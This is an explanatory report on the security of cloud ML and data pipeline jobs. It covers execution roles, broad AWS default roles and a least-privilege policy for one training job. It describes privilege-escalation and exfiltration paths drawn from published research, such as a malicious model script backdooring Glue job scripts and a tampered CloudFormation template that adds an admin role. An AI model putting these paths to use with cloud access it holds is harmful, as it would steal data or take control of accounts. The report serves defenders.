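# Security of machine-learning and data pipeline jobs: cloud permissions, artifact checks and data theft through compromised steps

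## Pipeline jobs and the permissions they run with

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns raw data into a working model. One step collects the data, another cleans it, another trains a model on it, and later steps test the model and put it into service. Data teams build similar pipelines that move and reshape records without producing a model. Each step has its own code, inputs and outputs, and a pipeline job is an automated run of that code. Many jobs run on a schedule on rented cloud machines, with nobody watching.

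A job needs an identity before it can open a file in the cloud. Cloud providers use identity and access management (IAM) to control what each identity may do to each resource. A job runs with the permissions of an identity called its execution role. If an attacker gains control of one step, the damage depends largely on what that role can read, write or start. Security teams try to limit the damage through least privilege, which means granting an identity only the permissions its task needs.

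### From submission to output

A training job on SageMaker AI, the machine-learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts when a data scientist, or a scheduler acting for one, sends the service a request. According to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Provides Training Information*, the request specifies a container image (a package holding the training code and the software it depends on), the location of the training data, and the algorithm's settings. The data is usually in S3, Amazon's file store, which groups files into buckets. The request also specifies an execution role.

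On AWS, a role is an identity with permissions but no long-term password or access key. AWS's *IAM roles* describes it as available to anyone who needs it and is authorized to use it. A policy is a document that defines permissions, and AWS evaluates the relevant policies whenever an identity makes a request. An execution role has a permissions policy, which lists the actions and resources it covers, and a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, the trust policy names the SageMaker service and is the same for all execution roles, so how tightly a role is restricted depends on its permissions policy.

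The person submitting a job needs permission to pass the job's role to SageMaker, but does not need the role's own permissions. Suppose an analyst cannot open a customer database, but can submit jobs and pass a role that can open it. The analyst can then write a job that reads the database and saves a copy where the analyst can read it. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those originally granted. Anyone who can submit jobs and pass roles therefore has roughly the same access as the most powerful role they can pass.

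SageMaker then assumes the role and prepares the container. According to AWS's *roleArn*, the role must allow SageMaker to read the input data, download the image, write the finished model and logs, and publish metrics during training. Inside the container, the training data can appear as ordinary files, with one directory for each part of the dataset and the algorithm's settings in a file nearby. SageMaker also sets any environment variables specified in the request. Programs in the container can read these named values, so AWS tells users to keep secrets and tokens out of them.

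Code needs credentials to access anything beyond the files delivered to it. On an ordinary cloud machine, it gets the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address that code can reach from inside the machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS automatically supplies new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Amazon's container services work similarly. AWS's *Container credential provider* describes how its software libraries fetch credentials from a web address given in the container's settings. The programmer therefore doesn't have to handle a key when writing code to read a file from a bucket.

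The job runs the code and saves the finished model to the output location. The model is an artifact, a file that a step produces or consumes. Datasets, container images, scripts and software packages are also artifacts. The next step picks up the model and repeats the process under whatever role it has.

Other clouds work in broadly the same way but use the words differently. Google Cloud defines a "role" as a collection of permissions, which an administrator grants to an identity. In this report, "execution role" means the identity a job runs under on any cloud. Google Cloud also creates and manages identities called service agents, which let its services act in a customer's project. They exist outside the project, the console's IAM page hides them by default, and many of them receive their permissions automatically. An identity that the customer never created can therefore act in a project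 with powerful permissions. The closest AWS equivalent is a service-linked role, whose permissions an administrator can view but not edit.

### Why a library holds the same permissions as the job

When a request arrives at a storage bucket, the cloud provider checks its credentials. These identify the role but not which code inside the container sent the request, so the check treats requests from the team's training script and from a charting library somebody installed last week the same way.

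AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the metadata, which includes the role's temporary credentials. Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* states that all code on a virtual machine can obtain tokens for any managed identity (Azure's counterpart to an execution role) available there. If a team gives one machine a weak identity for routine work and a strong one for publishing models, code meant to use the weak identity can also obtain tokens for the strong one. Microsoft calls the machine the security boundary, and its *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* describes other kinds of resource as working similarly.

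Two features of these systems do little to stop a malicious library that is already running in a job. Azure's metadata service refuses requests that lack a particular header, which guards against an outsider who tricks a web application into fetching an internal address, but the library can add the header itself. Credentials also expire; the sample token in Microsoft's documentation lasts just under an hour. Expiry limits how long a stolen copy works, but a library still running in the job can request a new one.

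A model file can be as dangerous as a library, because many Python programs save models as pickles, a file format that can run code when a program loads it. Loading someone else's pickle may therefore run their code with all the permissions of the job that loaded it.

SageMaker can separate the code from the role. With network isolation on, the container receives no AWS credentials and cannot make outbound calls, even to S3. SageMaker uses the execution role outside the container to copy inputs in and outputs out. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) describes isolation as optional. By default, containers can reach the internet, and AWS gives the example of a publicly available library that reads a customer's data and sends it to a remote host. Isolation greatly limits what such a library can reach, but the library can still read the dataset SageMaker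 provides and corrupt the model the job writes.

### Reading and writing do different damage

An attacker who compromises a step can copy any data the step's role can read to a place outside the environment that the attacker controls. This is called exfiltration. The attacker can also alter any file the role can write, which does harm later, when another step loads or runs that file.

Tests on real companies' systems show that attackers can do each kind of harm with few permissions. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins, describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team performed in exercises for its clients. In one scenario, the attacker finds AWS credentials in an organization's public GitLab account. With read-only access to S3 and SageMaker, the attacker can list the registered models and download all their files. In the next scenario, the attacker can also write to S3 but still has read-only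 access to SageMaker. The attacker replaces a pickled model with one that contains hidden code, and when the organization deploys the model, the code gives the attacker control of the machine that serves it. Write access to S3 was therefore enough to take over a machine in SageMaker, where the attacker could change nothing directly. These scenarios begin with stolen credentials rather than a compromised pipeline step, but S3 applies the same policies in both cases.

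Hawkins also tested an attack through source code. The attacker finds an access token for a code repository on a shared drive and uses it to edit a project file in the repository. The training environment pulls the updated file and runs it, which gives the attacker access to the SageMaker machine. Using access to one system to reach another is called lateral movement. Hawkins reports that the attacker will frequently find credentials for further systems, such as model-tracking servers and company data stores, in the machine's environment variables. A job can therefore reach systems that its role does not cover if its environment contains credentials for them.

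As the repository case shows, any step that can write another step's code can act with that step's permissions. No permission check fails, because the second step still runs under its assigned role and only its instructions have changed. Code here means anything a step will execute, including scripts, container images, software packages and pickled models, as well as the files that define the pipeline. To find everything a step can reach, a defender starts with the step's own permissions, adds those of every step whose code it can write, and repeats this for each added step until no new steps turn up.

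Pillar Security, an AI-security company, lists over-broad job permissions in its SAIL risk catalogue. The example in the entry *Insecure ML & Data Pipeline Jobs* is a compromised step that takes models or sensitive data. The 2.0 entry, *Insecure ML, Data, and Agentic Pipeline Jobs*, replaces the compromised step with a workflow file that an AI tool has modified, and recommends reviewing such files before merging them.

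The second harm depends on a later step trusting a file, so that step can check the file first. The simplest check uses a digest, a short value that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. If the file changes, so does the digest. But a digest stored beside the file gives little protection, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too. A signature is stronger because the approver makes it with a private key, and others can use it to check who approved the file and that it is unchanged.

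This protection depends on who can read the key. Mondoo, a security company, carries an advisory about a SageMaker programming library that protected the results of remote jobs with a secret key. The library used the same key to create and verify the check value, and anyone with permission to view a training job's details could read the key. A person who also had write access to the job's output location could forge a result that passed the check. When the person who had submitted the job retrieved the forged result, the attacker's code would run in that person's own Python process.

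### Five steps, four stores

A small example pipeline has five steps (ingest, preprocess, train, evaluate and deploy) and four stores (raw data, features, models and reports). Features are the cleaned, numerical form of the data that a model learns from. Permission to read a store counts as one grant, and permission to write to it counts as another.

| Step | Must read | Must write | Grants needed | Grants with one shared role |
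|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | none | raw data | 1 | 8 |
| Preprocess | raw data | features | 2 | 8 |
| Train | features | models | 2 | 8 |
| Evaluate | features, models | reports | 3 | 8 |
| Deploy | models | none | 1 | 8 |
| Total | | | 9 | 40 |

If all five steps share a role that covers every store, the pipeline has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 grants, but the work needs only 9. The other 31 are unused on a normal day, and they persist partly because excess permissions don't make a job fail.

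Real policies are more detailed than the example. For instance, they separate listing files from reading them. But steps do need different permissions. According to AWS, creating a model for deployment on SageMaker requires only read access to S3, whereas a training job has to read, write and list. The example's shared role is also realistic. One ready-made AWS policy gives job roles access to storage along with permission to publish models, invoke functions, write logs and manage network connections. AWS's *Permissions*, part of its advice on secure machine-learning platforms, gives notebooks (where people write and try out code) and jobs separate roles, but uses one job role for processing, training and tuning. A team that followed this pattern and ran preprocessing and evaluation as processing jobs would have three of the five steps under one identity.

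If the evaluation step installs a malicious library, the shared role gives that library all eight grants. It can copy the raw data, including any names and addresses that preprocessing was supposed to remove. It can alter the features so the next training run learns from bad data, or overwrite the finished model before the deployment step collects it. If the models are pickles, overwriting one also lets the attacker run code in the deployment step, with whatever access that step has to the live service.

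With separate roles, the library has three grants. It cannot access the raw data or replace features or models. It can still write a false report, which is serious if a person or a script uses the report to decide whether a model goes live. It can also copy the features and every model in the store. Evaluation has to read models under either arrangement, so narrowing the role by store will not prevent that theft. Preventing it requires limiting where the step can send data.

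The nine grants also rest on the assumption that each store holds passive files, which is false for pickles because loading one can run code. The training step needs two grants, to read features and write models. If evaluation and deployment load its models as pickles, a compromised training step can run code with their permissions, so it can also read models and write reports. In the worst case, every store holds files that run code on loading. A compromised ingest step, which has permission only to write raw data, can then take over preprocessing, then training and evaluation, then deployment. It ends up with seven of the eight possible kinds of access, lacking only the ability to read reports, because no step in the pipeline has that permission.

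## AWS default roles for SageMaker, Glue, EMR and Ray

A team can end up with a role like the example pipeline's shared role without choosing it, because a setup tool creates it automatically. Aqua Security researchers Yakir Kadkoda and Ofek Itach studied these default roles on AWS in *Shadow Roles* (May 2025). They found that roles meant for one service could change files that other services depend on. In some cases, an attacker could use this access to take control of the whole AWS account.

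Default roles are meant to save work. AWS (2023) introduced a guided setup tool for Glue, its service for preparing and moving data, that set a default role for new jobs. It told customers they no longer needed to read documentation or attach policies by hand. But the designer of a default role cannot know which buckets a customer will use, so the surest way to make the first job work is to grant access to all of them.

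### What the defaults allowed

The study covers SageMaker, Glue, EMR (Amazon's service for large data-processing jobs) and Ray (an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across many machines).

| Service | Default role | Access to S3 at the time of the study |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Execution role from the single-user "quick setup" | List any bucket, and read and write objects in it |
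| Glue | AWSGlueServiceRole | AmazonS3FullAccess |
| EMR Studio, the notebook environment for EMR | Runtime role for notebooks | AmazonS3FullAccess |
| Ray | ray-autoscaler-v1, which Ray creates in the customer's account | AmazonS3FullAccess |

AWS writes and maintains AmazonS3FullAccess as a managed policy, which customers can attach to their roles but not edit. AWS's *AmazonS3FullAccess* shows that the policy allows every S3 action on every resource. A job with this policy can read, write and delete files and change who else can access a bucket. SageMaker's default role had a slightly narrower custom policy. Aqua Security treats the two policies as almost equivalent, and they were for the attacks in the study, which need only to list, read and write files.

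"Every resource" also includes buckets in other people's AWS accounts, if the bucket owners allow access. An attacker can set up a bucket that accepts uploads from the victim's role, and the role's own policy then doesn't stop a compromised job from copying data there.

### How access to storage becomes control of other services

Several AWS services keep working files in S3. Glue stores its job scripts there, and CloudFormation stores its templates, which describe the cloud resources it creates. The Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets developers write those descriptions in a programming language, uploads its output to a staging bucket before deployment.

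A role that can write to these buckets can change what the other services do, even without permission to use those services directly. The same thing happens inside a pipeline when one step can overwrite another step's code. A role with access to every bucket can also affect services unrelated to the pipeline, including the ones that create roles and grant permissions.

The buckets are easy to find because their names are predictable. Glue bucket names begin with "aws-glue-assets", followed by the account number and region, and CloudFormation bucket names begin with "cf-templates". SageMaker, EMR and CDK use similar patterns. AWS's Glue documentation refers to the default names of buckets and scripts.

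Aqua's researchers had already shown in 2024, at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences, that an outsider could exploit predictable bucket names. According to The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025), the outsider creates a bucket under the expected name in a region the customer has not used yet, and controls its contents once the customer starts work there. An attacker who holds one of the default roles has an easier job, because they can search the account for existing buckets, where the files are already in use.

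### From a downloaded model to Glue's scripts

In the first of the study's two scenarios, the attacker needs no access to the victim's AWS account. The attacker publishes a model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, and someone at the victim's company deploys it on SageMaker. The model comes with a Python file called inference.py, a normal way to specify how SageMaker loads a model and makes predictions with it. SageMaker calls one function in the file when it loads the model and another when a prediction request arrives, so the attacker's code runs under the SageMaker execution role.

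The code uses its permission to list any bucket to find the job scripts in Glue's buckets, and its permission to write objects in any bucket to add a backdoor to those scripts. When Glue next runs one of the scripts, the backdoor runs under the job's role and can steal that role's temporary credentials.

Setting trust_remote_code=False before loading the model would not have stopped the attacker's code in inference.py from running. That setting only controls whether Transformers, Hugging Face's programming library, may run Python code that comes with a model, and SageMaker's model-serving software calls inference.py separately. Avoiding pickles would not have helped either, because inference.py is an ordinary Python script.

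Aqua Security built a working version of this attack. AWS logs from the test show that the code ran and planted a backdoor in every Glue asset bucket in the account. This is good evidence that the hardest step, getting from SageMaker to another service's files, works. How much an attacker gains from the last step depends on the account's Glue jobs, because the attacker gets a job's credentials only if that job runs again.

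### From a Glue job to an administrator's role

In the second scenario, the attacker already has access to the account and can create or edit Glue jobs, start them, and pass a role to them. The managed policy AWSGlueConsoleFullAccess alone grants enough permissions for this. Aqua Security considers the scenario more realistic for an insider, or for someone who already has a foothold, than for an outsider.

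First, the attacker creates a job that runs under Glue's default role, or edits one that already does. Permission to edit jobs and pass the role makes this possible, as it does for the analyst who submits SageMaker jobs. AmazonS3FullAccess then lets the job list the account's buckets and watch for new CloudFormation templates. When a template appears, the job adds a role with administrator permissions to it before CloudFormation finishes processing it.

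S3 permissions cannot create that role, so the attacker relies on whoever deploys the template. If that person is allowed to manage IAM roles, CloudFormation creates the extra role along with the intended resources, and the attacker gains administrator access. Otherwise, the attempt fails. CDK's staging buckets improve the attacker's chances because people typically deploy the templates in them with elevated privileges.

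Giving each Glue job its own role would narrow this path, as would denying all data jobs access to deployment templates. The deployment process could also detect an altered template by checking the exact file it is about to use against a digest recorded before the upload.

The study provides logs for the first path but not for this second one, which it describes step by step as a possible attack. Neither scenario comes from a real breach. The researchers do not estimate how many accounts had these roles or how often attackers have used them, and their employer sells a product that flags overly broad roles. However, there is little dispute about the permissions themselves, because AWS later changed them.

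### What AWS changed

In the statement Aqua Security published, AWS confirmed that CDK, Glue, EMR and SageMaker "are operating as expected". It also said it had resolved the issue by modifying the policies for the default roles. These claims are compatible if AWS regards the problem as poorly chosen permissions rather than a software fault. Every step in both scenarios used a permission that the role had.

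The researchers report that SageMaker's default role now covers the S3 buckets that the setup process creates, and EMR's covers the bucket that the customer configures when creating a Studio. AWS restricted the permissions it grants when it creates the Glue role, and added advice on least privilege to the documentation. In its documentation for Lightsail, a simple hosting service, AWS used to tell users to attach AmazonS3FullAccess to support a WordPress plugin, but now tells them to create a specific bucket with a narrower policy. AWS also emailed affected customers to say that they needed to restrict their current default roles themselves.

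AWS made sure that CDK uploads files only to buckets in the user's own account. This protects against an outsider who creates the expected bucket first, but not against a role inside the account that can write to the genuine bucket, as in the second scenario.

AWS evidently changed which permissions new default roles receive, but not the AmazonS3FullAccess policy itself. Its statement mentioned modifying "particularly the AmazonS3FullAccess policy", and The Hacker News reported that AWS had modified this policy for default service roles. However, AWS dates the policy's last edit to September 2021, and the policy still grants full S3 access. Any role that still has it attached therefore has as much S3 access as before.

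### Why older roles stay broad

A role created by a setup tool belongs to the customer, and later changes to the tool do not alter it. AWS could narrow old roles by removing permissions from the managed policies attached to them. However, according to AWS's *Amazon managed policies for Amazon SageMaker AI*, services sometimes add permissions to these policies but do not remove any, so that updates will not break customers' existing permissions. AWS cannot easily tell whether a nightly job needs a bucket or merely has access to it, and removing access that the job needs would stop it.

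The owner therefore has to find the old roles and change them. Searching for AmazonS3FullAccess by name will miss some, because SageMaker's default role had a custom policy with much the same effect. To find them all, the owner has to check what each policy allows, including policies written directly into a role.

On SageMaker, the owner can edit the existing role or assign a different one. AWS warns that editing a role changes the permissions of every user, workspace and domain (SageMaker's term for a team's whole environment) that assumes it. After a quick setup, the domain, the user's profile and the shared workspaces all run under the same role, according to AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*. A single edit can therefore close the gap in all of them, but it can also break everyone's work.

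In June 2026, the same page's edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud still listed AmazonS3FullAccess among the policies on a new quick-setup role. That conflicts with AWS's statement to Aqua's researchers that it had narrowed the defaults. The page may be out of date, or the defaults may differ between AWS's clouds. An administrator can check a particular account by reading the role's policies.

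### What newer SageMaker roles can still do

Removing full S3 access does not isolate SageMaker from Glue, because SageMaker execution roles commonly also carry the managed policy *AmazonSageMakerFullAccess*, which the setup tool attaches. This policy lets a role start Glue jobs and read, write and delete objects in any bucket with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in its name. Glue's asset buckets have "aws-glue" in their names, so the role can still overwrite the scripts that the attacker altered in the first scenario, unless a bucket policy or company-wide restriction blocks the write. This conclusion is based on the policy's December 2024 text, not a new test, since the published study does not include a rerun after AWS's changes.

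The policy also lets a role pass any role in the account to SageMaker, as long as the passed role's trust policy names the service. If a company has a new, narrower execution role but keeps an old default role that can write to every bucket, malicious code running under the new role can start another SageMaker job under the old one. This is a good reason to delete unused default roles as well as restrict the ones in use.

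AWS describes the permissions in AmazonSageMakerFullAccess as "fairly broad" and says they are meant to allow anything a user might want to do in SageMaker. The security company Palo Alto Networks points out that the policy gives quick-setup roles access to Glue and to Lambda, a service that runs small functions on request.

AWS has continued to add to the defaults. *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds with model customization ready* (AWS, June 2026) announces that quick setup now takes under twenty seconds and attaches an additional policy for customizing existing models. Owners of existing environments have to add this policy to their roles themselves, as they do with new restrictions.

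According to AWS, the added policy lets a role read and write only in buckets that have "sagemaker" in the name and belong to the role's own account. The object permissions in the older AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy lack the account condition, so they would allow an attacker to copy data to a bucket in another account if its name contained "sagemaker". Permissions from several policies add up, so attaching the narrower policy to a role that already has the broader one doesn't remove any access.

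Glue's defaults are similarly mixed. According to AWS, its guided setup now asks which S3 locations to grant access to, so the customer can limit access to a few buckets. The setup also attaches AWSGlueConsoleFullAccess to the users and roles the administrator selects, which is the starting access for the second scenario. What they could do with that access depends on which roles they can pass to Glue. For administrators who create a Glue role by hand, AWS still gives AmazonS3FullAccess as an example policy to attach, but notes that they might prefer to write their own policy for specific buckets.

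### Ray's default has not changed

Ray needs a separate fix because its role comes from Ray's own code. When a user starts a Ray cluster on AWS, Ray creates the role in the user's account and attaches the AmazonS3FullAccess policy, which the study found hardcoded in the source code. An attacker who compromises a machine in the cluster could then tamper with the files of Glue, CloudFormation and the other services, as with AWS's old defaults. Aqua Security tried to contact Ray's security team but had received no reply when it published.

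In January 2026, Ray's documentation still described full permissions for S3 and for EC2, the service that provides virtual machines, as the default for machines in an AWS cluster. A compromised machine can therefore read and change files in S3 and start, stop or delete other machines in the account. The documentation calls this "a good default for trying out Ray clusters" and explains how to supply a different role for security reasons. The description is fair for a trial in an empty account, but if the account also holds production data and deployment templates, the trial cluster can reach all of them.

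Ray has an optional feature that sends logs and metrics to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and comes with another role. The added permissions Ray lists include sending commands to machines and passing roles. If the role also keeps full control of EC2, code on one machine may be able to start a new machine under a more powerful role, depending on which roles it is allowed to pass. Replacing only the S3 policy would not prevent this.

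The researchers name Ray, but they found that many open-source projects create roles with full or nearly full S3 access, often to avoid breaking features or to spare users from selecting buckets. Some do this through Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from configuration files. AWS's changes to its own defaults do not affect these roles, so a company has to check what each installer created in its account.

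## A least-privilege role for one training job

Suppose a company called Acme trains a model on SageMaker every night to predict which customers are about to leave. Like the training step in the five-step example, the job reads features from one store and writes a model to another. The input location, output location and container image are the same every night, so Acme can list in advance everything the job needs.

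### The policy before and after

Acme's old role uses AWS's broad sample policy for training jobs, which applies every permission to every resource. Acme also let the role use any encryption key. The new role allows the same kinds of actions, but mostly on this job's own resources.

| Purpose | Actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| List input files | s3:ListBucket | every bucket | bucket acme-data, only names starting with churn/features/ |
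| Read training data | s3:GetObject | every bucket | acme-data/churn/features/* |
| Save the model | s3:PutObject | every bucket | acme-models/churn/* |
| Use an encryption key | kms:Decrypt, kms:GenerateDataKey | every key | one key, only through S3 |
| Log in to the image registry | ecr:GetAuthorizationToken | all | all |
| Pull the container image | ecr:BatchCheckLayerAvailability, ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer, ecr:BatchGetImage | every repository | repository churn-train |
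| Write logs | logs:CreateLogGroup, logs:CreateLogStream, logs:DescribeLogStreams, logs:PutLogEvents | every log group | the training-job log group, with entries only in streams starting with churn- |
| Publish metrics | cloudwatch:PutMetricData | all | all |

**Listing.** A prefix is the first part of a file's name in S3, and people use it much like a folder. Permission to list applies to a whole bucket, so the new policy limits it with a condition on the prefix. Without the final slash, the rule would also cover churn/features-old/.

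AWS's narrowed sample policy allows reading and saving in one statement that covers both the input files and the output path. A compromised job could then alter its training data and corrupt the next night's model. Acme's policy separates the two actions, so the job cannot write to its input. The job can still overwrite earlier models under its output prefix. If Acme turns on versioning, S3 keeps the earlier copies, and the role has no permission to delete them.

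The role needs Decrypt on the encryption key so that S3 can read encrypted files, and GenerateDataKey so that it can encrypt new ones. The "only through S3" condition stops someone with the role's credentials from using the key directly. AWS's guide lists Encrypt instead for jobs that specify a key for their output, so Acme should try a short run and add Encrypt for the same key if the run fails. A job that encrypts its machine's disk with a customer key also needs CreateGrant.

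Pulling the image requires both a registry login and permission to pull from the image's repository. That permission covers every version of the image in the repository, so Acme specifies the version by putting the image's digest in the job request. If the request uses a label such as "latest" instead, anyone who can move that label can change what the job runs.

**Logs and metrics.** All training jobs in the account share a log group, and each job writes to streams that begin with its own name. The new policy stops this job from adding false entries to other jobs' logs. The permission to publish metrics keeps its wildcard, as in AWS's narrowed sample, so a compromised job could still publish misleading numbers.

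AWS's ready-made policy for job roles, AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, dates from June 2026. AWS limits it to the customer's own account, but a job with it can still read and write every S3 bucket in that account and use every encryption key there through S3.

With the old role, a malicious library in Acme's job could rewrite Glue's scripts, as Aqua Security's test code did. The new role prevents that, but the library can still copy the customer features or hide code in the model, because the job needs access to both.

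### How AWS combines policies

Other policies also affect what the role can do. According to AWS (2025), a request fails unless a policy allows it, and a single matching deny in any applicable policy blocks it. Anything the role's own policy allows must also fall within several limits, where they exist:

- A permissions boundary sets the most that one role's own policies can allow it to do.
- A service control policy sets the most that identities in an account can do. A company with several accounts manages these policies centrally.
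- A resource control policy sets the most that anyone can do to an account's resources, such as its buckets.
- A session policy limits a single use of a role, if whoever assumes the role supplies one.

None of these limits grants access. Leaving resource policies aside for a moment, the role's effective permissions are:

(role's policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organization policies) − explicit denies

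The symbol ∩ means "what both allow". If Acme's boundary allows only S3 and logging, the job cannot decrypt its data even though its policy includes Decrypt. Removing a boundary may increase what an identity can do, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, so Acme has to control who can remove boundaries as well as who can edit policies.

Resource policies, which an owner attaches to a bucket or key, can grant access beyond what the role's own policy allows. Within one account, an allow in either policy is enough for most resources. An old bucket policy that names Acme's role can therefore let the job read a bucket that its new policy leaves out. A permissions boundary still limits a grant to the role, but not a grant that names one particular session of the role. Acme can close this gap with an explicit deny on every S3 file outside the two prefixes. Access to a bucket in another account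 generally requires permission from both accounts.

An encryption key's own policy must explicitly allow access, so Acme has to check it as well as the role's policy. AWS recommends this check when a training job fails with an access error. Trust policies must also allow access explicitly.

### Who can start or change the job

To start the job, Acme's scheduler needs permission to create training jobs and to pass the job's role (iam:PassRole). Acme lets the scheduler pass only this role and uses the iam:PassedToService condition to limit the recipient to SageMaker. The role's trust policy already allows only SageMaker to assume it, so the condition is a second safeguard in case someone later adds another service to that policy.

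The condition gives much less protection if the PassRole permission covers every role. AWS's sample notebook policies and AmazonSageMakerFullAccess both allow this, so forgotten roles with broad permissions can still be passed. AWS describes a newer managed policy that requires the role's name to contain "SageMaker", but the names of old default roles often do. AWS says that IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for checking policies, gives a security warning when a policy allows PassRole with an asterisk for the role.

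Acme's training role cannot create jobs or pass roles, so code inside the job cannot use it to start another job under a stronger role. Acme can also watch for unusual submissions with Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, which runs every ten minutes and rates its alerts as high severity.

Restricting PassRole does not prevent changes to resources that already have a role. Grzelak's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, published by the cloud-security company Plerion, explains that AWS checks PassRole only when someone sets a resource's role, not when someone later changes its code. Someone who can edit a SageMaker notebook machine can therefore add a start-up script that runs with the notebook's role, even without permission to pass that role.

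Grzelak wrote proof-of-concept code for notebooks and thinks the method also works in SageMaker Studio. AWS had not replied to the report when Grzelak published. Grzelak doubts that the method counts as a vulnerability and calls it a side effect of the platform's design, but recommends treating permission to change start-up code as permission to run any code under the role. The warning sign in the logs is that someone who does not normally manage a notebook stops, updates and restarts it.

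The same weakness affects other AWS services, and tools often miss it. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a library of paths for gaining permissions in AWS. The library distinguishes passing a role to a new resource from modifying a resource that already has one. Modifying a resource works only if a suitable one exists and something will run the changed code. The open-source tools that Datadog evaluated missed 27 of the library's 65 paths.

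SageMaker fixes a training job's role and image when it creates the job, so an attacker would try to change the next run. They could replace the image, alter a script the job downloads, or edit the schedule that submits the job, so Acme needs to restrict all three as carefully as PassRole.

### Building a policy from logs or code

Few teams know their jobs as well as Acme does, but they can have AWS draft a policy from a role's past activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes how the tool does this using up to 90 days of CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests. The owner then fills in resource names and reviews the draft. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists a limit of 100,000 log files and 25 GB of data per draft.

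The main weakness is that logs show only the actions a job has already used. If a job uses an action in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing that action in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an action used in 2% of runs, the chance of missing it in 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a nightly job observed for the full 90 days, the chance is 16%. Acme would need 149 runs to get it below 5%.

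The problem is worse when a job has several rare actions, because the logs are more likely to miss one. If five actions each occur independently in 2% of runs, the chance of missing at least one in 50 runs is about 90%. The independence assumption also fails for work that follows the calendar. If a job archives its data only at the end of the year, the archiving won't appear in logs from March to May.

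The tool does not identify individual actions on S3 files, which is most of what Acme's job does, and it leaves out PassRole because CloudTrail does not track it. It also reviews denied requests, so someone has to check each line of the draft. If a malicious library tried and failed to read a forbidden database, the draft could include permission to read it.

Code analysis avoids the problem of rare actions because it examines every branch of a program, including those that have never run. In *IAM Policy Autopilot* (2026), AWS researchers Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues tested a tool that finds AWS requests in source code and works out which permissions they need. Its policies were sufficient for nine of ten synthetic applications and eleven of twelve parts of a working chatbot. One failure came from a missing entry in the tool's map of how AWS services call each other. The researchers have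 since added that entry. The other failure came from a request hidden inside a helper library.

These results don't show how well the tool works for machine learning, because the researchers excluded two parts of the chatbot that needed SageMaker machines they could not get. Acme's training script might not mention S3, since SageMaker copies the data into the container. The tool also uses wildcards when it cannot work out a resource's name. Its policy for an example program that uploads files to S3 allows uploads to any bucket, which is the excess access Acme is trying to remove.

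The same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model since surpassed by newer ones, to write policies for the chatbot. With a basic prompt, only one of the twelve parts worked in all five trials. With instructions to use wildcards for resources, eleven did. In August 2026, AWS extended IAM Policy Autopilot to cover policies for deploying cloud resources (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026).

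For a routine SageMaker training job, the job request is a better starting point for writing the role than logs or code. It contains the input and output locations and the container image, and AWS tells users in its guide to narrow the role to those values. Logs and code are still useful for finding other services that the script calls.

### How common excess permissions are

Most recent measurements come from companies that sell tools for finding or removing excess permissions. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (February 2026) reported that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive and that 18% of organizations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could assume. It also found that 49% of identities with critical excess permissions were dormant. A Tenable manager told Information Security Buzz that "dormant" meant unused for 90 days or more. The report used anonymized data from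 cloud and business environments between April and October 2025, extended through December for the AI findings.

Inactive roles are easier to count than roles with excessive permissions, because the count only requires checking whether each role was used during the period. They are also easy to fix, although a role for an annual job would look abandoned most of the year. Another of Tenable's figures is harder to interpret. Tenable wrote on its blog that 52% of non-human identities have critical excess permissions, but the manager said that 52% of organizations have such identities, which could be true even if very few identities had the problem.

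Other vendors give more extreme numbers. Sonrai Security, which sells permission controls, gives a figure for permissions in the title of *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, but the text gives one for identities, about 8% of which use sensitive permissions. Quinn's *99% of Cloud Accounts Over-Privileged, Fuelling Identity Attacks* reports a figure from the security company ReliaQuest for the third quarter of 2025. If a single unused permission makes an account over-privileged, a figure near 100% is unsurprising and does not show how many accounts are in serious danger.

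Filieri and colleagues found that even the best possible selection of AWS managed policies allowed, on average, 51 times as many actions as their ten synthetic applications needed. AWS has an interest in promoting its own tool, but this result reflects poorly on its ready-made policies. The researchers also cite a 2026 academic study in which Elvis Yeboah-Duako and Pubali Datta compared the code of real Lambda applications with their policies and found that excess permissions were systemic and worst where policies used wildcards.

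Few companies use central policies to limit the damage. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of customer organizations, mostly using data from September 2026. It found that 55% restricted access to trusted accounts or networks in some way, but only 2.3% used service control policies for this and 0.4% used resource control policies. Datadog sells cloud-security products, and its customers may pay more attention to their systems than other companies do.

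### Whether narrow roles slow research

Narrow roles do break jobs. In the chatbot test, one part failed 12 of its 16 scenarios because the generated policy lacked a permission. AWS warns that a SageMaker processing job can't be created if conditions are added to its network permissions. In a training job, a missing permission to save the model may show up only after hours of expensive computing. Researchers also change datasets and tools often, and waiting for an administrator each time would slow them down.

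Finding the right permissions takes time. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *IAM Role Permissions to train Hugging Face model on Amazon Sagemaker*, a user whose training job kept failing complained that there was very little documentation on the permissions it needed. Filieri and colleagues say that developers often attach very broad policies to avoid this work and then indefinitely postpone narrowing them.

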